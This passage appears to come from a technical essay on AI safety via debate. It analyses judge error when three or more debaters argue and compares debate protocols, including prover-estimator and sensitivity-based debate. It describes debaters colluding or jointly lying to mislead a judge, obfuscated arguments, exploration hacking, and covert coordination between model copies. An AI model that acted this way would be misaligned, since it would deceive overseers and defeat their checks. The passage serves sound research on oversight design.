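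The judge's tie-breaking rule matters just as much. If the judge tosses a coin when two debaters disagree, each has a 1/2 chance of being picked whatever it says. Only ε then affects their choice of answer, so two slightly hostile debaters both give the false one.

The result for two debaters also requires them to split a fixed reward. Suppose instead that every debater on the winning side received a full unit. If the first debater gave the false answer, the second would get 1 by agreeing and 1 + ε by telling the truth, which is less when ε is negative, meaning that the debaters have even a very slight preference for misleading the judge. The second would therefore agree, and the first, expecting this, would choose the false answer. Irving and colleagues warned about this kind of joint lying.

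Most of the difference between odd and even numbers comes from a judge who treats more debaters as more evidence. The designer could instead give each side the same argument budget of T pieces of evidence, however many debaters it had. If the truth were easier to support, a single debater could win with it against any number of opponents. If all the earlier debaters had given the false answer, the last one would get 1 + ε by telling the truth, compared with 1/n by agreeing with them. The earlier debaters would foresee this and tell the truth too, whether the number of debaters was odd or even. But if the falsehood were easier to support, the same reasoning would lead all of them to give the false answer.

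## Debate error when three debaters argue

In Sornwanee's model, debaters never run out of evidence and every piece counts almost the same, so the larger side wins however weak its case. Real evidence is finite and some pieces matter more than others, so to work out how far a third debater can move the judge from the truth, we need a model that tracks which facts the judge has heard. Kovařík and Carey analyse such a model for two debaters, called feature debate. Their main proof relies on the debaters having opposed rewards at one step, and that step fails when a third debater joins.

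### Feature debate

In this model, the world is a list of features, w = (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, …), each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a quantity f(w), also between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge needs repair. The game follows the rules of the general debate game, except that the answers a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are numbers and each argument reveals one feature to the judge. A coin toss decides who starts, each debater reveals N features, and nobody may repeat a feature.

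Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters do not lie about features. They justify this by letting the judge check one feature per debate, so that an opponent can point out a false statement and the judge can confirm that it is false. One check may be too few for three debaters, because if two of them lie about different features, the judge can catch only one.

The judge knows the prior probability of each possible world and applies Bayes' rule correctly to each feature. Its one weakness is that it ignores the debaters' selection of evidence. The judge in Sornwanee's model has the same weakness.

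After 2N arguments, the judge's belief b is the average value of f over the worlds that are still possible, weighted by their probability. Each debater loses by the distance between its own answer and b, and gains by the distance between its opponent's answer and b:

u<sub>1</sub> = |b − a<sub>2</sub>| − |b − a<sub>1</sub>|, and u<sub>2</sub> = −u<sub>1</sub>.

### The error bound for two debaters

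Suppose debater 1 has given the higher answer. As the judge's belief b rises from a<sub>2</sub> to a<sub>1</sub>, debater 1's reward rises and debater 2's falls. Outside that range, both rewards stay constant. Every shift in the belief therefore either helps one debater and hurts the other or leaves both unaffected, and this step needs two debaters.

The argument phase is then a tug-of-war over a single number. If the debater who wants a high belief speaks first, the belief ends at

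L = max min max min … b,

where each "max" is that debater's choice of the next feature to reveal and each "min" is its opponent's. If the debater who wants a low belief speaks first, the order of the choices is reversed and the belief ends at

H = min max min max … b.

Speaking after the opponent is never a disadvantage in this model, so L is at most H.

The coin toss makes the two orders equally likely. Debater 1 therefore expects

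½(|L − a<sub>2</sub>| + |H − a<sub>2</sub>|) − ½(|L − a<sub>1</sub>| + |H − a<sub>1</sub>|).

For any answer a, the sum |L − a| + |H − a| equals the width of the interval from L to H plus twice the distance d(a) from a to that interval. The widths cancel, which leaves d(a<sub>2</sub>) − d(a<sub>1</sub>). (The paper's appendix gives half this amount, but the mistake does not affect the result.) Each debater therefore does best by choosing an answer in the interval, where d(a) = 0, whatever the other debater does.

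This proves Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8. The optimal answers are exactly those between L and H, so the worst possible debate error under optimal play is the larger of |L − f(w)| and |H − f(w)|.

The lemma also suggests a way to detect a bad debate. If both answers lie between L and H, whoever argues second gains |a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>|. When L and H are far apart, speaking order matters a lot, and the worst-case error is at least half the distance between them. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend treating a large effect of speaking order as a sign that the debate is not leading to the truth.

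Human judges show such an effect, though in the opposite direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without a deliberately added bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. Kovařík and Carey had allowed for this possibility, since first impressions can anchor a person's judgment.

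### How long the debate has to be

The debate error is zero if f depends on at most N features (Proposition 9). Either debater can then reveal all of those features without help, so the belief must end at f(w), and L and H both equal the truth.

The guarantee can fail with just one more relevant feature, as Proposition 10 shows with two examples. In the first, f is 1 if N + 1 particular features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature could have been any number between 0 and 1, so the judge assigns zero probability to an unseen one being exactly 1. Suppose all N + 1 features do equal 1. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, and its opponent uses its turns to reveal irrelevant features. The judge is then certain that f is 0 when it is actually 1, the largest possible error.

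In the second example, the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 fair coins landed heads. The probability stays at ½ until the judge has seen every coin, and either debater can keep it there by revealing none of them. The only optimal answer is ½, so the error is ½ in every world. L and H are equal, so the order of speaking has no effect, which shows that a debate can pass the test for speaking order and still have a large error.

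If heads are rare in the coin question, however, the judge assumes that every unseen coin is tails, so each newly revealed head flips its belief from nearly 0 to nearly 1 or back. If there are enough heads, the last debater to speak can choose the verdict.

Debaters can also stall. Suppose f drops to zero if a rare problem occurs, unless an equally rare fix is also present, and the judge initially ignores both. If the dishonest debater uses one argument to reveal the problem, the honest debater has to use one to reveal the fix. If the fix has k parts, the honest debater needs k arguments to answer that single argument.

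For some questions, debate error can be small even when debaters disclose far less than everything. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and feature i can change f by at most C/2<sup>i</sup>. Then with N arguments per debater, the debate error is at most C/2<sup>⌊√N⌋</sup>, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. With sixteen arguments per debater, the error is at most C/16. A debater can guarantee this bound by revealing more digits of the features that can change f more.

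### Independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey derive an exact formula for the case where the question is how likely some fact X is and the features are independent pieces of evidence about it. Independent here means that once we know whether X is true, learning one feature doesn't help us predict another.

The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of X divided by the probability of not-X. A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Feature j adds

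ev<sub>j</sub> = log [P(w<sub>j</sub> if X is true) / P(w<sub>j</sub> if X is false)]

to the judge's log-odds. One debater reveals the N features with the largest positive values and the other the N features with the largest negative ones. If the judge starts at p<sub>0</sub>, the final log-odds are

p<sub>0</sub> + (the N strongest points for X) − (the N strongest points against X).

The order of speaking makes no difference, so there is a single optimal answer. The error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence each side had no time to present.

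In the bridge example, suppose the judge starts at log-odds of 0. Four inspection findings favour repair, with strengths 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and four count against it, with strength 1 each. All the evidence gives 5 − 4 = +1, or a probability of 0.73. With two arguments each, the debaters bring the judge to 3.5 − 2 = +1.5, or 0.82. This is 0.5 higher in log-odds because the findings they leave out have a total strength of 1.5 for repair and 2 against. The optimal answer for both debaters is 0.82, so the debate error is 0.82 − 0.73 = 0.09.

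If debaters present their strongest points first, none of a debater's remaining points can add more than the one it just made. The judge can therefore stop early once the trailing debater's remaining points could not move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers. With two debaters on the trailing side, the judge would have to allow for the remaining points of both.

### What changes with a third debater

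A second search of the literature, in December 2026, turned up no general theorem on debate error with three or more debaters. Sornwanee's theorems come closest, but they cover a much narrower case. Other recent theory keeps to two debaters. The judge in Chen and colleagues' model also adds up log-odds, but it hears messages that nobody can verify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) has a Proposer, who predicts a label, and a Responder, who tries to refute it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, list debates among three or more agents as future work. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) does prove guarantees for a user with many AI advisers, but they depend on some mixture of the advisers' goals coming close to the user's own, which is a different model. **The three-debater results below are original working and do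 not come from any of these papers.**

The first thing to settle is the reward. A natural extension gives each debater the average distance of the other two answers from the judge's belief, minus the distance of its own:

u<sub>1</sub> = ½(|b − a<sub>2</sub>| + |b − a<sub>3</sub>|) − |b − a<sub>1</sub>|,

and likewise for debaters 2 and 3. The three rewards add up to zero, and the debater whose answer is closest to the belief gets the most. The table shows the rewards when the answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

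| Judge's final belief | Debater answering 0.2 | Debater answering 0.5 | Debater answering 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| **0.5** | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| **0.6** | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The debater with the lowest answer still pushes the belief down and the one with the highest still pushes it up, as they would with only two debaters. The middle debater tries to bring it to 0.5. If the belief is at 0.6, the middle and low debaters both gain by lowering it. Once it falls below 0.5, the middle debater joins the high one in raising it.

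The formulas for L and H assume that debaters choose each argument to either maximise or minimise the same number. The middle debater does neither, so with three different answers we cannot write the final belief as a chain of "max" and "min". The final belief then depends on the middle answer, the speaking order and which features remain. If two debaters give the same answer, they want the same belief, so the debate again has two opposing sides, one with 2N arguments and the other with N.

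### When one debater can reveal everything

Proposition 9 still holds with three debaters. Suppose f depends on at most N features, and let t be the true answer. Any debater can answer t and reveal every feature that f depends on. The judge's belief then ends at t whatever the other two debaters do, and the first debater's reward is the average distance of the other two's answers from t.

In an equilibrium, no debater earns less than it could by switching to this plan, so each one's reward is at least the average distance of the other two answers from t. Across all three debaters, the rewards total zero, and the averages total the sum of the three distances from t, since each distance appears in two of the averages, with weight one half. This sum is therefore at most zero, which is possible only if all three answers are true. The proof works for any number of debaters.

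Kovařík and Carey suggest another reward rule, which divides a fixed reward in inverse proportion to each answer's distance from the belief. If debaters whose distance is zero share the whole reward, any of three debaters can secure at least a third of it by telling the truth and revealing everything, and more than a third if another debater has answered falsely.

We can relax the requirement of full disclosure. If one debater can guarantee only that the belief ends within ε of the truth, the same addition shows that the three answers are on average within 2ε of it. The result for arguments that reveal one digit at a time therefore also extends to three debaters, with a weaker bound.

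With three debaters, the truth can be an equilibrium on harder questions than with two. Suppose f depends on more than N features but no more than 2N, and all three debaters give the true answer t. If one switches to a false answer, the other two can together reveal all of those features. Both gain by doing so, and the debater that switched loses.

But the truth may no longer be the only equilibrium. With three fair coins and two arguments per debater, it is also an equilibrium for all three debaters to answer ½. A debater who switches to the true answer can reveal only two coins, and the other debaters will not reveal the third because they want the judge's belief to stay at ½.

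### The bridge with three debaters

Each debater can make only two arguments, so the debate can't reveal all eight findings about the bridge. If a third debater joins the side against repair, that side can present all four of its findings, while the other side presents its best two. The log-odds fall to 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. If the third debater argues for repair instead, the log-odds rise to 5 − 2 = +3, or a probability of 0.95. The evidence is the same in both cases and every statement is true, yet the debate error grows from 0.09 with two debaters to 0.35 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

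The effect disappears once both sides have time to present everything. The table gives the final log-odds, with the probability in brackets.

| Arguments per debater | One debater on each side | Extra debater against repair | Extra debater for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | +1 (0.73) | 0 (0.50) | +2.5 (0.92) |
| **2** | +1.5 (0.82) | −0.5 (0.38) | +3 (0.95) |
| **3** | +1.5 (0.82) | +0.5 (0.62) | +2 (0.88) |
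| **4** | +1 (0.73) | +1 (0.73) | +1 (0.73) |

Allowing more arguments does not always reduce the error. Two debaters with one argument each happen to reach exactly the right answer, because the findings they leave out cancel each other out.

So far we have placed the third debater on a side. If all three choose their own answers instead, any answer from 0.38 to 0.95 can be an equilibrium, provided they all give it. For example, if all three answer 0.50, a debater who switches to a higher answer loses because the other two push the belief down to 0.38, and one who switches to a lower answer loses because they push it up to 0.95. With two debaters, only 0.82 was an equilibrium. Adding a third makes the true answer, 0.73, possible but doesn't favour it over the others. Two debaters can also gain by switching together from any of these shared answers, much as they can in the majority game.

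A third debater can correct the error by taking the middle position. Suppose the other two have answered 0 and 1 and have already made their strongest arguments, which left the judge's log-odds at +1.5. A third debater who has answered 0.73 and still has both of its arguments can reveal one finding against repair, which lowers the log-odds by 1, and the finding for repair that raises them by 0.5. The log-odds are then +1, the value that all the evidence supports.

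However, the reward does not favour that answer. When the other two debaters answer 0 and 1, the middle debater earns ½ whenever the belief exactly matches its own answer. It could have earned the same reward by answering 0.38 and then revealing the two remaining findings against repair. If it speaks last, it can choose among several outcomes, and only a preference for the truth would lead it to choose 0.73.

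The other debaters can also interfere by holding back. Suppose that in each round the debater against repair goes first, the debater for repair second, and the middle debater third. In the first round, the debater against repair reveals a finding worth −1, the debater for repair reveals the strongest finding in its favor, worth +2, and the middle debater reveals another finding against repair, worth −1. The log-odds are then 0. In the second round, the debater against repair reveals another finding, which lowers the log-odds to −1. If the debater for repair now reveals its best remaining finding, worth +1.5, the log-odds rise to +0.5, and the middle debater adds 0.5 to reach +1.

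If the debater for repair instead plays the weaker point, worth 1, the log-odds are 0 and the remaining points for repair are worth 1.5 and 0.5. The middle debater can then bring the belief to 0.82 or 0.62, but not 0.73. It plays the point worth 1.5 because 0.82 is closer to its answer. The debater for repair has therefore raised the final belief by using a weaker argument, which could never happen in the two-debater version with independent evidence.

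### Budgets per side

The swings between 0.38 and 0.95 come from giving each debater its own budget of arguments. If each side had a budget of two arguments, the side against repair could present findings worth 2 and the side for repair findings worth 3.5. The judge would end at +1.5 whether the debaters were split one against one, two against one or ten against one. The range of possible shared answers would also shrink to the single value 0.82, because a debater who broke away would have as many arguments as the rest combined.

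This repair restores the two-debater result, including its error of 0.09. The designer would have to raise the budget to four arguments per side to remove that error too.

A budget per side can also leave honest debaters with too few arguments. In the example where N + 1 features must all equal 1, two honest debaters with N arguments each can present the whole proof, but they cannot if they share a budget of N. Similarly, when each false alarm takes two arguments to answer, two honest debaters can keep up with one who stalls only if they have separate budgets. The budget has to suit the case that takes more arguments, and the designer may not be able to tell in advance which case that is.

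Turns need the same treatment as arguments. If three debaters speak in random order, a side with two of them speaks last two thirds of the time. When the last speaker decides the verdict, that alone gives the larger side an advantage. Alternating between sides, with a coin toss to decide which side starts, removes this advantage.

Court rules can already treat several parties as one when limiting argument time or jury challenges. In appeals, Tennessee Courts' *Rule 35* normally gives 30 minutes of oral argument to "each side requesting the same relief". The official comment explains that several parties with a common interest form a single side and may ask for more time if needed. In federal civil cases, the United States Code's *§1870. Challenges* (2023) lets each party reject three jurors without giving a reason, but several plaintiffs or several defendants may count as a single party,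 or the court may allow extra challenges.

Both rules leave some discretion to the court because it is not always clear who belongs to which side. Debate has the same problem when answers are numbers. On a yes-or-no question, the answers define the sides, but with numerical answers, two allies could answer 0.30 and 0.31 and claim separate budgets. A fixed rule could group debaters by whether they want the belief to rise or fall, but a debater in the middle could want either, depending on the current belief. Tennessee Courts let more than two lawyers or parties speak for a side when its members have "diverse interests", which requires someone to judge whether the difference is real.

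A shared budget also lets one teammate weaken the other's case. If a debater added to the repair side used one of the side's two arguments on the finding worth 0.5, the judge would end at log-odds of 2 + 0.5 − 2 = +0.5, a probability of 0.62. This would lower the debater's own reward, so it would do this only if it also benefited from the other side's success.

Another remedy is to change how the judge decides. In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the judge knows that the debaters select their evidence and announces in advance a rule that exploits this. In their example, two economists disagree about whether minimum wage increases go with higher productivity. One has 32 supporting historical cases and the other has 8, but the judge has time for only a few from each and doesn't know who has more. If each economist may present one case, the judge first ranks every possible pairing of an economist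 with a case at random, and the economist who then presents the highest-ranked pairing wins. This rule has a 20% chance, 8/(32 + 8), of wrongly picking the economist with fewer cases. If the judge instead asks for sets of four cases and ranks the sets, one economist has 35,960 possible sets and the other has 70, so the error falls to about 0.2%.

Adding a third economist raises the question of budgets again. If two economists share the 8 cases and the judge ranks each economist's cases separately, each case gets two chances at a high rank. If each economist then presents one case, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 20% to 16/48, or 33%. Ranking each case only once per side returns that chance to 20%.

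## Which protocol guarantees hold against a coalition

The error bound for feature debate no longer holds with a third debater because its proof needs two opposed rewards. Theorems from complexity theory instead show what an honest debater can achieve against a dishonest opponent, whatever the opponent's motives. Whether such a theorem still holds with more debaters depends on which opponents it covers. Some cover every possible opponent, including a group of liars acting as one. Others show only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and that reply may fail once the liars change their strategy.

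### Doubly-efficient debate

Irving and colleagues assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption for the honest debater, who does little more work than solving the problem directly would take. The judge does far less work. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question from the debaters or the judge. The debaters have learned to predict its answers, so only the judge's questions take up people's time.

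In the simplest version, Alice claims that a procedure of T steps gives the answer yes. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is clear. Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is correct, she can write a record without mistakes, and no objection succeeds. If her answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. The check requires at most one human judgement, however long the record is.

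If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the true answer is no, an honest Bob ensures that the judge accepts Alice's claim with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol requires c to be above one half and s below it, and in this simple version, c is 1 and s is 0.

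A second version allows for disagreement among people. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and both debaters contribute to a random number that decides the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any point, and the judge then asks many people the disputed question and compares their answers with Alice's probability. For example, Alice might be reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and say that a rater has a 3/4 chance of finding a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob objects and about 3/4 of raters find one, Alice wins.

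Here c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The theorem requires that a small change in people's judgements changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of judgements the judge needs then grows with K<sup>2</sup> and does not depend on the length of the procedure. For K = 1, the published protocol still has the judge collect about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though the proof was not designed to keep this number low.

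The protocol also needs Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. It allows human judgements to vary, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some of the steps.

### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which is that debaters can zoom in on one small part of a large argument, as in the prime-counting debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of this recursive method, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw.

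Suppose Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

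Their protocol relieves Bob of the search. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. A random draw from these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false for the moment, and this in turn makes the current claim true or false.
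4. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 0.9 and add that exactly one is false, which fits his view that x is not prime. To gain anything, Alice has to pick a range and say that 0.9 is too low. If human judgement settled it at that point, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

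Bob could use the same trick against a good argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true sub-claims. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and the majority decides. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the result, which is slightly more than a quarter, so ρ is just under 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, because a one in ten chance of error in each can be enough to guarantee that one is false.

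The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching Bob late in the debate makes up for everything an honest Alice lost earlier. If an honest prover can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, she has a single strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average over the random draws, where d is the depth of the debate. This strategy works on all but a small share of questions and against every estimator, however powerful.

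The guarantee for an honest estimator is weaker. For every strategy the prover might use, some reply limits her average reward to about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions she answers correctly. That reply can depend on the prover's strategy, so the guarantee does not provide a single reply that works against every prover.

The proof constructs the reply for one fixed prover. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, then looks for any test, built from the prover's behaviour, that can distinguish these probabilities from the truth. It adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference and repeats until no test succeeds. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. It only shows that a suitable estimator exists, and that this estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover if each claim has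 only a few sub-claims.

The guarantee therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then plays its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this in training by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

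### Debate based on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, gives a protocol for the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but now she must also say which are true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion by a rule everyone agreed on in advance, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one until the judge can check it directly.

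The measure of sensitivity also tells Bob how to choose. He gives each sub-claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of at least 0, so that the following holds for every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion:

Σ t<sub>i</sub> over the answers in the set ≥ 1.

The smallest total weight that meets this condition is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. In the example of the 99 papers, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the total weight is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

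To prove that this works, suppose Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers. Reversing all her wrong answers would then change the conclusion, so their total weight is at least 1. The weights of all her answers sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the probability that he reaches a false claim the judge can check is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, whatever Alice does.

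If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of defeating a false answer in each debate. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. With 293 repetitions, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of surviving. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, the lowest level would have about 970,000 claims to check.

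The paper describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters on every individual question. This is exactly true for Alice, who always wins when she is honest. It is true for Bob only after enough repetitions, when his chance of catching a false answer is so close to 1 that no other strategy could do noticeably better. In a single debate, if Bob knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better to pick it.

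Alice still needs an argument below the sensitivity limit, and she has to know the answers to her sub-claims. Her ten ranges have a sensitivity of 10, so with a limit of 4 she would lose immediately. Even an honest Alice with a correct mathematical proof would lose if she split it into ten steps that all had to be right. The paper shows that this restriction is hard to avoid, because if every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs about ρ<sup>d</sup> judgements to find a flaw reliably.

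The table compares the three protocols. "Claimant" stands for Alice's role and "critic" for Bob's.

| Protocol | An honest claimant succeeds against | An honest critic succeeds against | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubly-efficient** | Every critic | Every claimant | The claimant can write out the whole argument in steps a person could check |
| **Prover-estimator** | Every critic, on most questions | Each claimant, on average, with a reply that depends on the claimant | Few sub-claims at each step; an honest claimant needs a stable argument |
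| **Sensitivity-based** | Every critic | Every claimant, after enough repetitions | The argument stays below the sensitivity limit, and the claimant can answer the sub-claims |

### Treating dishonest debaters as one opponent

None of these papers considers a third debater. **The argument that follows is original working and does not come from them.**

A guarantee that holds against every possible opponent also holds against a coalition of any size. Suppose one of three debaters is honest and the other two plan together to mislead the judge. They can talk in private, share random numbers and divide the work, but the judge and the honest debater see only their messages, and a single dishonest debater could have sent the same ones. It makes no difference whether promises, a shared reward or shared model weights hold the group together. The guarantees of doubly-efficient debate and the sensitivity-based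 protocol extend to coalitions in this way, as long as the rules of the debate still let us treat the coalition as one opponent.

A guarantee holds against a coalition only if the honest debater can make the moves that the proof relies on. Suppose Alice gives a false answer in a doubly-efficient debate with two critics, Bob and Carol. Bob is honest, but Carol is secretly working with Alice. If the rules allow only one objection and Carol gets in first, she can object to a correct step. The judge checks that step, finds nothing wrong and accepts Alice's false answer. Because the coalition has members on both sides, it can't be treated as a single opponent.

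The judge can prevent this by allowing each critic a separate objection and accepting Alice's answer only if all of them fail. An honest Alice can survive any number of objections if human judgements never vary, but if they do, each extra check is another chance for her to lose by bad luck. The proof for doubly-efficient debate allows an honest Alice to lose up to one check in fifty this way. With twenty critics and independent checks, she could lose the debate about a third of the time, unless the judge collected more judgements for each check.

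A coalition generally must not get more turns or arguments than the single opponent in the theorem, so budgets should be set per side rather than per debater. Separate objections are an exception, but an honest Alice can withstand them only while the checks are reliable. The judge must also ignore how many debaters back an answer. In all three protocols, the verdict depends on checking a particular claim. If the judge gave weight to the number of backers instead, two liars could outvote one honest debater, and the theorem would no longer apply.

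Only half of the guarantee for prover-estimator debate carries over to coalitions. An honest prover can succeed against any number of dishonest estimators, provided they submit one joint set of probabilities. The guarantee is weaker for an honest estimator facing two dishonest provers. If we treat the pair as a single prover, a good reply exists by the theorem. But an estimator that has learned to respond to each prover separately may have no defence when they coordinate. It may also need more computing power, because the proof constructs the estimator's strategy from its opponent's, which is now the pair's joint strategy.

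If every debater is dishonest, none of these guarantees applies as written. The sensitivity-based protocol may be adaptable to this case, because Bob does not need to know which of Alice's answers are false. He only has to calculate the weights and pick a sub-claim at random. A program under the judge's control could do both in his place, and no coalition could recruit it.

This would turn the debate into an interactive proof with a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops these proofs for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, they work if the result can withstand errors in a small fraction of the black box's answers, or if the black box has a simple algebraic structure, which human judgement probably lacks.

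### Resisting a coalition and deterring one

The argument about merged opponents shows that a coalition cannot mislead the judge if it leaves out a capable, honest debater. It does not show that debaters lack a reason to form a coalition, or that any of them will stay outside it. Even if honesty is a dominant strategy for each debater, they may all gain by being dishonest together.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how. As in the earlier example, two debaters can each gain 0.8 by exposing the other's flaw, but the bonus for mutual silence is now 0.5 instead of 1. The table lists debater 1's reward first.

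| | Debater 2 exposes the flaw | Debater 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 exposes the flaw** | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| **Debater 1 stays silent** | −0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each debater scores higher by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, exposing it scores 0.8 rather than 0.5, and if the other exposes it, 0 rather than −0.8. Both do better if both stay silent than if both expose it, but a promise alone would not keep them silent. Rewarding the pair's combined score would, and repeated debates could. If each stays silent until the other breaks the agreement, a debater who breaks it gains 0.8 once and nothing afterwards, so keeping the agreement is worth more whenever the chance of another debate is above 3/8.

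This joint gain is possible because the rewards in the table do not always add up to zero. With three or more debaters, zero-sum rewards alone do not prevent joint gains, as the majority game shows. They do if each debater i can, by being honest, guarantee itself a reward of at least g<sub>i</sub> whatever the others do, and these guaranteed rewards add up to zero. When everyone outside a coalition is honest, they receive at least their own g<sub>i</sub>, so the coalition cannot get more in total than its members could have guaranteed themselves by being honest.

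A doubly-efficient debate with two critics can meet this condition. Suppose Alice gets 1 if the judge accepts her answer and −1 if not, while Bob and Carol each get −1/2 if the judge accepts it and 1/2 if not. When judgements do not vary, Alice can guarantee herself 1 by being honest, and each critic always gets at least −1/2, so the guaranteed rewards add up to zero. If Alice gives a false answer with Carol's help, Bob's objection leaves Alice with −1 and Carol with 1/2, a total of −1/2, whereas a true answer would have given the two of them a total of 1/2. In the majority game, the three debaters have one unit to share, but none of them can guarantee itself any of it alone.

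### Equilibrium in the debate safety case

Even a strong guarantee is of little use unless training leads models to play the debate game well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in this case is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results.

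Their argument rests on four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, that the system makes few errors in any such equilibrium, that the error rate stays low during use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors. The equilibrium is between the debaters' policies, meaning how they play across all debates.

Such an equilibrium rules out only gains that one debater could make alone. A safety case for three debaters would also have to rule out gains that debaters could make together, either by proof or by testing what each pair could achieve.

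Buhl and colleagues regard exploration hacking as the main threat to their first claim. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying some successful strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Training would then appear to have converged even though better play was available. The danger seems greater because the same model plays both sides during training, so it could hold back the same arguments in both roles.

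One test the paper suggests is to keep Alice's policy fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the two were not holding back. With three debaters, a developer could extend the test by training each pair on its combined reward while keeping the third debater fixed. But further training would not reveal much if the model also held back during the test, and the paper says nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration.

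The paper also leaves several forms of collusion to separate arguments. The research agent might coordinate covertly with another copy of the model that advises the developers, or with the model that stands in for the human judge. Copies working on different tasks might also coordinate without communicating, because they are the same model. The paper's overall view is that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

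### Unwanted information in honest debates

All these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can reach the correct verdict, follow the rules and still influence the judge in other ways. A debater can usually choose which of many true points to present and in what order. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance as the cause, although nobody has asked about the cause.

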